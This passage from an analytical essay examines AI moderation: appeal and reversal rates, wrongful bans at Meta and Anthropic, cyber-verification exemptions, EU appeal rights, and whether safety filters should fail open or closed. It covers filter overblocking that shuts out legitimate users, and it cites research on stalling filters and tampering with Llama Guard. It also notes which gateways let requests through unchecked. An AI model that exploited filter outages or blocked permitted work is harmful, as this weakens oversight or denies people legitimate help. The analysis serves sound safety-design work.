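Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate". It is a poor substitute for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 3% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those. It has then admitted 9,000 mistakes, so the known error rate is 0.9%. The true rate depends on the 970,000 removals that nobody appealed:

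| Unappealed removals that were wrong | Total mistakes | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 57,500 | 5.8% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 30% |

The last row is probably too high, because people who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal. The first is almost certainly too low, because some people with a good case never see the notice or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. (The table also assumes that the platform decides every appeal correctly.)

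Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of the company's removals may have been mistakes (quoted in SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal*, 2026). At that rate, the imaginary platform would have made 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes, and its 9,000 reversals would have repaired between 4.5% and 9% of them. The earlier calculation, in which good appeals justified a stricter filter, depends on this share of mistakes repaired, which a reversal rate doesn't measure.

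Reversal rates also depend on how willing reviewers are to change a decision. YouTube's 9.6% could mean that its removals are accurate or that its reviewers are reluctant to overturn them. SHEIN's 93.5% could mean that it removes products carelessly or that it restores them once the seller sends in a missing document.

Rechecking a random sample of removals would give a better estimate. Meta now publishes a figure for wrongful removals, which SmarterArticles reports as less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. The one-in-ten figure is a share of removals, not of all content, so the two can't be compared directly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes hundreds of billions of pieces of content, of which the company removed less than 1%. If it removed 1% and a tenth of those removals were wrong, the mistakes would come to 0.1% of all content, or 100 million wrongful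 removals for every 100 billion posts.

### Restoring content without a verdict

US copyright law offers a remedy that doesn't require the service to decide who is right. When a service removes an upload because a copyright owner complained, the uploader can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that she believes the removal was a mistake. The service passes this to the owner. To protect itself from a claim by the uploader, the service must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the owner goes to court first.

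This avoids the queue for a reviewer and the problem of missing evidence. But uploaders have to give the owner their names and addresses and accept that they can be sued, which may deter people who are in the right. The wait of at least two weeks can also be too long. In October 2008, John McCain's presidential campaign complained to YouTube that the wait would keep its removed videos offline for much of the time left before the election.

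A counter-notice wouldn't work for a blocked answer about oleander, because it relies on an opponent who knows about the dispute and can sue. A poisoner's intended victim knows nothing about it, and a poisoner would be willing to sign a false statement. Counter-notices suit temporary suspensions better. OpenAI's seven-day limit on access to its cybersecurity models is somewhat similar, because it ends without the user having to win an appeal.

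### Wrongful bans at Meta

In the summer of 2025, Facebook and Instagram users in several countries reported waves of account bans that they couldn't explain. Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting some Facebook groups, including ones about birdwatching and parenting. Some banned users were accused of child sexual exploitation, for which Meta can close an account after one violation. SmarterArticles reports that Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, posted a video of herself with her daughter and then lost the business account she had built over nine years. Meta refused her appeal, but restored the account and apologised after the broadcaster ABC asked about it.

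In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. That month it also flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud. Hanson runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta rejected her appeal a week after she filed it, told her it would permanently delete her information, and ruled out another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

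Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. That may well be true, and a few upsetting cases can't disprove it, but a lower error rate doesn't help people the tools still ban by mistake. Meta also reported that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

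Hanson works from Portugal, so the Digital Services Act covers her. If software alone decided her appeal, as Constantin's account suggests, that would seem to break Article 20 of the Act. She could also go to Appeals Centre Europe, whatever Meta told her about further reviews. But Meta had supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, so she would most likely get a default decision that Meta could ignore.

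Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. The centre would have turned away a European in her position, despite the severity of the accusation. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened.

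Paying doesn't guarantee a human reviewer either. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. She paid US$14.99 for a Meta subscription that she thought would include human support, but a chatbot closed her case.

### What the Oversight Board has said

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation independently, decided its first case about a banned account in June 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 2026) upheld Meta's decision to close an Instagram account that had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, but criticised how Meta bans accounts in general.

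More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's conditions. Many came from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said they couldn't appeal or download their files, or suspected that software had decided their appeals. These people chose to write in, so their comments can't show how common the problem is. The Board can't take up their cases because it has no power to hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts; it received the June case through a referral from Meta.

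The Board wants users to get detailed reasons, including whether software took part in the review, and a chance to explain in writing why the decision is wrong. It asks Meta to give priority to borderline cases, not to have a person review every appeal. It also objects that Meta has no penalty between ordinary strikes and a permanent ban for a single, very serious violation. A long but temporary suspension would sometimes be fairer and would limit the damage when the accusation is false.

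In the same case, Meta also made a serious mistake in the other direction by failing to review the threats promptly. It acted on them only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew. Archer and Rodney also needed outside help before Meta corrected its decision, so personal connections or press attention seem to get results that the official route doesn't.

A second case may lead to more detailed rules. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), announced on 2 December, concerns an Instagram account that had posted only a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders. A human reviewer made the original decision, and the user didn't appeal. The Board will consider when a name or a picture is enough to justify a ban.

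### What a restored account doesn't give back

A successful appeal reverses the block, but it can come too late and leave some losses unrepaired. If a business earns $200 a day through Instagram, 65 days without the account costs it $13,000, and some of its customers will have gone elsewhere. Ault, who works in marketing, told reporters that potential clients could no longer see her portfolio. She also worried that friends would think she had blocked them. None of these people would learn what had happened just because her account was restored.

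A company that deletes a banned user's files soon after a failed appeal can't restore them if it later finds that the ban was a mistake. Exporting their data, which Anthropic usually allows, lets banned users keep a copy even if their appeal fails.

An accusation of child abuse can also reach the police. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Restoring the user's account doesn't withdraw the report. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic made 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images, which is very reliable. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, where mistakes are more likely.

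### How many bans AI companies reverse

Anthropic publishes figures on its bans and appeals every six months. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025), Anthropic's January 2026 update, its latest report, and the campaign site No AI Lockout, which reproduces the appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
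| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. The types of account it bans may also have changed. The company bans people both for misuse and for opening an account in a country it doesn't serve, and the totals don't separate the two, so we can't tell from them how often a safety filter leads to a wrongful ban.

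Reversal rates leave out mistaken bans that nobody appealed. In the latest period, Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans, but about 11 million banned accounts never appealed. If 1% of those bans were mistakes, that would be 110,000 accounts, more than twice as many as were restored. Many of the 11 million probably belonged to spammers with hundreds of accounts each, who had no reason to appeal.

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a comparable worldwide count. It releases spreadsheets of its moderation in the EU, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, these record warnings as suspensions and can list several actions for one piece of content. Adding up the entries would therefore overstate how many people lost access.

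Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that if Anthropic has paused a whole organisation, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review. Since July, Anthropic's privacy policy has also let it offer some flagged users an identity check before banning them. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* says this is mainly for accounts suspected of fraud. The check is better for an honest user than an immediate ban, if she has an identity document and is willing to send it.

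OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons, and users who aren't told the reasons will find it hard to argue against them. The company also warns that it can act against people who misuse the complaints process.

### Applying for an exemption

Neither company offers a formal appeal against a single blocked answer. A blocked user can only send feedback or edit the request and try again. Someone whose work regularly triggers the filter can apply for an exemption.

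Anthropic's main exemption is for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels, all of which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
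| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None |

For Defense Access, an individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its registration details and confirm that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.

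Red Team Access requires background checks and evidence of expertise. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show a recent report or client reference. A freelance tester who applies as an individual can't get this level, even if she does penetration testing full-time. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

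Approval doesn't cover every use. A security firm must apply separately to use the program for clients, and it can't yet offer them a product in which they prompt the model themselves. Mass destruction of data, extortion and some other activities stay forbidden at every level. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into mistaken blocks, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which helps someone who sent the wrong document but not someone who doesn't meet the criteria.

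The program changes only the cybersecurity filters, so it wouldn't help the nurse. Biologists can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to Claude's most capable models for internal research. Anthropic's help page on Opus doesn't list a waiting time for the life sciences program. A hospital might not count as a life sciences organisation, and a student working alone clearly doesn't.

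OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. When it began as a pilot in February 2026, individuals could join by verifying their identity online, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team. OpenAI said then that it wanted very few users to need the program. It now has a general level called Daybreak Blue and a specialist level called Daybreak Red, which needs separate approval. According to OpenAI, approval for Blue covers only one person or service, one project, one model and one product, so someone approved in one OpenAI product can still trigger the filter in another. OpenAI's guidance on these checks gives no waiting time.

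### Identity checks and stored data

The most common complaints are about what applicants have to hand over. In November 2026, Claude Code found a simple security flaw in a product a software engineer was working on, but the filter stopped it before it could fix the flaw. In *Fuck your AI safeguards*, the engineer, techtipsy (2026), objected to waiting days for approval, sending a passport and letting Anthropic store the company's data to get permission to protect his own service. He switched to an open-weights model, GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. He also pointed out that criminals can use such models without approval.

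He was partly wrong about stored data. Organisations already exempt from data storage for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. But most applicants have no exemption, and Anthropic requires storage to detect misuse by approved users. OpenAI's Trusted Access doesn't automatically include zero data retention either.

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says Persona holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* raises the concern that the data includes a template of the user's face. Because people can't replace their faces as they would a stolen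 password, a leak from Persona would do lasting harm to people who had done nothing wrong.

Checking identities gives the filter information that the text of a request doesn't contain. Suppose a request to write an exploit has a 5% chance of being harmful, well above the drop threshold of about 1% in the earlier example. If the ratio of attackers to honest users is ten times lower among people who have passed the check, the same request from someone in that group has about a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and the filter should let it through. Approved accounts then become more valuable to steal, which explains the rules about keys and logins.

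Like appeals, exemptions help only the people who use them. Suppose a filter regularly blocks 1,000 honest security workers, 300 of them apply for an exemption, and the developer approves 240. The program then prevents future blocks for only 24% of the workers, even though it approves 80% of applicants. The remaining 760 include people who don't want to send a passport and people who don't know the program exists. A more accurate filter would help all 1,000 without requiring them to apply.

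### Does a chatbot user have a right to appeal?

In the EU, users' right to appeal depends on which part of a service took the action. Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms, which store material from users and spread it to the public. A public forum or a catalogue of shared chatbots fits that description much better than a private conversation does. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others. OpenAI's filing includes ChatGPT itself, but says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, so it is unclear whether they can challenge a blocked answer.

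Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that the European Commission put ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules on 31 August 2026, the first time it had done so with an AI chatbot. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. All three must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The strictest rules mostly require a company to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society. Classification as a search engine doesn't impose the duties on complaints and outside disputes that platforms have, so it probably gives a blocked ChatGPT user no new right of appeal.

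Article 17, the duty to give reasons, covers more services because it applies to any company that stores material for its users. ChatGPT and Claude store users' conversations and files, so a banned user could argue that the company must give her a statement of reasons. The argument is weaker for a blocked answer, because the Act deals with restrictions on material the user provided, and the filter stopped text the model was producing. No court seems to have settled either question.

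EU data protection law may offer another way to appeal. It gives people the right to ask for human review of some decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an account that one's business depends on could qualify, but a single refused question probably wouldn't. In the United States, no federal law gives chatbot users a general right to appeal, so they mostly depend on the company's own terms.

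Even a clear right under Article 20 would do little for the nurse, because the Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely way but sets no deadline.

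## What should happen when the filter itself stops working?

When a filter crashes, times out or runs out of capacity, it gives the service no score. The service then has to let everything through (fail open) or block everything (fail closed), unless its developers have prepared something in between. A filter that is only unsure about a request still gives it a score, so the service can respond by holding the request or using a weaker model.

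A middling score and a timeout both leave the request undecided, but a middling score means that the filter found something suspicious, while a timeout usually provides no information about the request. After a timeout, the best estimate of the chance that the request is harmful is therefore the base rate, which is far below the chance for the average flagged request. So blocking when in doubt can be a sensible rule for middling scores but far too strict for timeouts.

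A filter can fail to return a result even when nothing is broken. Amazon lets customers call its filter separately from its models, and in February 2025 it doubled the limit on these calls to 50 a second, according to AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025). AWS rejects calls over a customer's limit and returns an error. A sudden rush of users can leave some content unchecked, so the customer's software has to handle it.

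### Fail-safe defaults and fire exits

The argument for failing closed goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which lists eight principles for designing secure computers. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, the computer refuses everyone unless a rule lets them in, so if somebody forgets to write a rule, the computer refuses access.

The principle doesn't apply neatly to AI filters. The owner of a file can list the people who may read it, but nobody can list every harmless question in advance. A classifier instead blocks the few requests it identifies as harmful and lets the rest through, so it relies on exclusion even when it works perfectly.

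Exit doors are the usual counterexample. If a fire cuts the power to an electrically locked exit, the lock has to release, because people trapped inside may die, while an unlocked door will at worst let in a thief. Locksmiths call this kind of lock "fail safe" and one that stays locked "fail secure". Computer security engineers use "fail safe" to mean nearly the opposite.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, a later review, illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, and insiders can leave through it only in an emergency, so the door has a different rule for each group. A filter often can't tell which group a user belongs to, but a service can at least treat different kinds of request differently.

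### What 43 minutes of downtime costs

A filter that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a service receives 1,000 requests a second, about 2.6 million arrive during those 43 minutes. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, failing open lets through about 259 harmful requests, while failing closed refuses nearly 2.6 million legitimate ones.

The table adds a third option, a simple backup filter that catches 70% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. A wrongful block counts as a loss of 10, as before.

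| Response to the outage | Harmful requests let through | Legitimate requests refused | Total cost if a leak costs 1,000 | Total cost if a leak costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 259 | 0 | 259,000 | 259 million |
| Fail closed | 0 | 2.6 million | 26 million | 26 million |
| Backup filter | 78 | 13,000 | 207,000 | 78 million |

Failing closed is better than failing open only if one leak is at least about 10,000 times as bad as one wrongful block. That seems implausible for insults or song lyrics, but quite plausible for help with a dangerous pathogen. The backup filter is the least harmful of the three options when a leak is between about 700 and 330,000 times as bad as a wrongful block.

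The model will also refuse some of the 259 harmful requests by itself. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 assisted with 5.33% of the harmful prompts in Anthropic's test. At that rate, it would assist with about 14 of the 259. If all 259 were jailbreaks and worked as often as jailbreaks did against Anthropic's older unfiltered model, about 223 would succeed. Failing open is much less dangerous when the harmful requests are clumsy than when skilled attackers write them.

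Whether the downtime comes all at once also matters. If the filter times out at random on 0.1% of requests, the service can retry them. Of the month's 2.6 million timeouts, only about 2,600 would fail a second time, and failing closed for those would do very little harm. During a single 43-minute outage, retrying doesn't help until the filter is back. Retries can also make an overload worse, which is a reason to wait longer before each one. Anthropic's *Error reference* describes this approach in Claude Code, which retries temporary failures up to ten times before it shows an error.

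### What current products do

Microsoft's Azure service fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft. The response looks like a success but contains an error message in its filtering results, and Microsoft advises developers to check for it. Developers who find the error can fail closed by discarding the answer, but those who don't check will treat an unfiltered answer as a filtered one.

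Other faults on Azure can have the opposite effect. In April 2026, a customer on a support forum run by Microsoft (2026) reported an error about an invalid filter policy, and replacing the filter fixed it. This is only one report, but it suggests that a service can fail open when its filter is slow and fail closed when the filter's settings are wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Code fails closed, meaning that if the server returns no verdict on an action its automated reviewer has to check, it denies the action instead of running it unreviewed. The verdict can be missing because the check times out or because a company's own network software cuts the response short. OpenAI similarly advises blocking sensitive security actions when no reviewer is available.

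An ordinary fallback can also fail when the filter is working. If the weaker model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic warns customers to reserve enough capacity on the weaker model, or their fallbacks will become refusals when traffic is heavy.

Many companies connect their apps to models through a gateway, a program that can send each request to a filter first. MuleSoft sells a gateway that works with Amazon's filter, and LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that supports filters from several companies, including Fiddler. Mend offers a library that developers build into their own software. The table shows what happens by default when a check fails, based on these companies' documentation and on LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* and *Vigil Guard*.

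| Filter | Default when the check fails |
|---|---|
| Cygnal on LiteLLM | Lets the request through and logs the failure |
| Vigil Guard on LiteLLM | Returns an error |
| PromptGuard on LiteLLM | Blocks the request |
| Amazon's filter through MuleSoft | Rejects the request |
| Fiddler on LiteLLM | Blocks if the service is unreachable, but lets the request through if a detector inside it times out |
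| Mend's library | Continues |

Customers can change all of these settings, but a company that replaced Vigil Guard with Cygnal on the same gateway would go from failing closed to failing open unless somebody noticed the different default. NVIDIA's open-source library NeMo Guardrails has no single rule for failed checks either. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* advises developers to test what each check does after a timeout, a provider error or a malformed result.

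Malformed results are easy to overlook. LiteLLM treats a missing Cygnal score, or one outside the range from 0 to 1, as a failed check. Without such a rule, a program might read a missing score as zero and record the request as safe.

The time limit on each check also matters. LiteLLM waits up to 30 seconds for Cygnal by default, while MuleSoft waits 5 seconds for Amazon's filter. If Cygnal stopped responding, a service with a 30-second limit and 1,000 requests a second would have about 30,000 requests waiting at any moment. A shorter limit reduces the wait but makes some slow checks fail, so a service that fails open would let more content through unchecked.

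A fail-closed setting also has no effect on content that is never sent to the filter. API7's gateway doesn't screen uploaded or downloaded files, whatever settings the customer chooses, and the usage records don't show that the files weren't screened.

### An older version of the problem

Engineers who use Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, have faced this choice. Kubernetes can ask an outside program to approve each change before accepting it. If that program fails, Kubernetes rejects the change by default, according to its *Admission Webhook Good Practices*. But for programs that modify changes as well as checking them, the guide recommends failing open, which means letting the change through if the program fails, and having a second check inspect the result.

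OPA Gatekeeper, an add-on that enforces an organisation's rules, fails open by default. According to OPA Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, a later audit should find any violations it let through. This works because a badly configured program is still there when the audit runs. An AI service could likewise save unchecked conversations and scan them once the filter recovers. The scan might identify an attacker's account, but only after the attacker had read the answer.

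Failing closed can also prevent the filter from being fixed. iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay* recounts an outage at Jetstack, a company with deep Kubernetes experience. An automatic repair replaced the machines that ran a checking program. With no working checker, Kubernetes rejected every change, including the ones needed to restore it.

Gatekeeper could get stuck in the same way, but administrators can delete the rule that requires the check, because Kubernetes doesn't submit that change for approval. AI companies may need a similar fallback. If engineers normally repair a filter with the help of an AI agent, and the agent's commands need that filter's approval, somebody has to be able to repair it without the agent.

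### The case for failing closed

People quickly notice a service that refuses everything. Portal's *Fail-closed semantics*, from a small Kubernetes project, argues that a check that fails open when it breaks is "silently absent". If the check fails closed, the operator finds out within minutes instead of months. In the downtime example, a filter that failed open for a month before anyone noticed would let through about 259,000 harmful requests instead of 259.

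An alarm can solve much of this problem without blocking anybody. Acteon, another small project, counts every failure of its filter, whether the operator has set it to fail open or closed. It still fails closed by default, because operators who turn on a safety check expect the software to block an action if the check didn't run.

The better argument is that attackers may take advantage of the outage. Failing open looks cheap in the example only because harmful requests are so rare. If one attacker noticed the outage and ran a script that sent ten harmful requests a second, the harmful share would rise from 0.01% to 1%. That is roughly the level at which the earlier costs favour blocking. (It overstates the damage somewhat, because a thousand copies of one answer do little more harm than a single copy.)

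Attackers may also be able to cause the outage. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Shield to Target* that an attacker can stall filters that reason at length before deciding. Failing open then lets harm through, while failing closed denies service to legitimate users. When attackers can do this, a timeout is a warning sign, and the risk is higher than the base rate suggests. If the timeouts all involve one account or one document, the service could fail closed for those requests and keep serving everyone else.

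### The case for failing open

A fail-closed service refuses everyone during a filter outage, and nearly all of them are harmless. Normally, the nurse with the oleander question gets an answer unless the filter makes a mistake. During an outage, she can't get one however innocent her question looks, and neither can nurses at any other hospital that uses the service. Switching to another AI product may not help her if it depends on the same filter.

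Failing closed also lets an attacker shut a system down by disabling its filter. Somebody who wants to hurt a hospital could do this to its AI system without getting a harmful answer from it. The more people rely on the system, the more damage the shutdown does.

Attackers can sometimes deny service without disabling the filter, by making it block other people's legitimate requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied such attacks in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. In one test, Meta's Llama Guard 3 rejected more than 97% of legitimate requests. The attacker first has to tamper with the victim's software or the model, so a stranger can't do this just by using the same chatbot.

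The filter is still running and returns a verdict every time, so neither failing open nor failing closed would help these victims. The same was true of the faulty Codex reviewer in July 2026. Operators need a separate alarm for sudden jumps in the share of requests the filter blocks, and a way to switch to another filter or an earlier version. They should be careful about switching the filter off, since a real wave of attacks would also make it block more.

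### Between open and closed

A backup filter lets a service keep running with some protection. For example, if the server doesn't review a Claude Code session at all, Claude Code sends its checks to a separate classifier. This classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, or on another model if the customer's provider doesn't offer Sonnet 5.

A filter and its backup often fail together. If each worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, both would be down at once for less than three seconds a month. But copies of a checking program can share a machine, a network switch or a power supply, according to OPA Gatekeeper. Two AI filters can also share a faulty update or misclassify the same unusual text, so a simpler filter of a different kind may be a better backup than a second copy of the main one.

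A service can instead send everyone to a weaker model until the filter recovers. Unchecked answers from that model should do less harm, and most people could carry on with their work. But if the weaker model normally handles 5% of requests, it suddenly has to handle 20 times as many, and it may become overloaded too.

Queueing keeps every request until the filter can check it. In the downtime example, 2.6 million requests would be waiting at the end of a 43-minute outage. If the filter could then check 1,100 requests a second while 1,000 new ones kept arriving, it would need more than seven hours to clear the queue. At 2,000 a second, it would need another 43 minutes. Queueing could suit a company that processes documents overnight, but most people with a chatbot question would have left. The service could check new requests first, so that they didn't wait behind questions nobody needed answered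 any more.

When the filter fails, a service that runs agents can decide separately what to do about each type of action. If Claude Code's classifier is overloaded, the agent can still read files, search, and edit files in its working folder, because those actions never go through the classifier. Other actions have to wait for a retry. If a conversation has grown too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asks the user to approve the action, or ends the job if no user is present. These failures will affect more people now that Anthropic is making automated review the default in most Claude apps.

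The best basis for the choice seems to be whether someone can undo the action. While the filter is down, an agent could be allowed to draft an email but not send it, or to edit a copy of a database but not the live one. Even reading can do lasting harm if the agent opens confidential files and can send their contents to an outside website. OpenAI tells developers of security agents to set independent limits on the files and networks an agent can reach. Those limits can keep working while the filter is down.

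A chatbot can't separate reading from acting in this way, because its answer may be the harmful part. It can separate topics if it has some way to recognise them. A crude list of words related to weapons and poisons might be enough for 43 minutes. It would stop the nurse's question about oleander but let through millions of requests about emails, recipes and homework. Attackers could avoid the listed words, so the list would work better in a short outage than in one long enough for them to learn which words it blocks.

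Whatever the service chooses, it should tell users when it refuses a request because a check didn't work. NVIDIA advises developers to return a safe response when a check can't reach a trustworthy decision. The nurse could get a message saying that the service can't check medical questions at the moment and giving the number of a poison centre. If she saw the usual notice about suspicious content, she might spend her ten minutes rewording the question. The service also shouldn't count these refusals towards suspension, or people who kept trying during the outage could lose their accounts.
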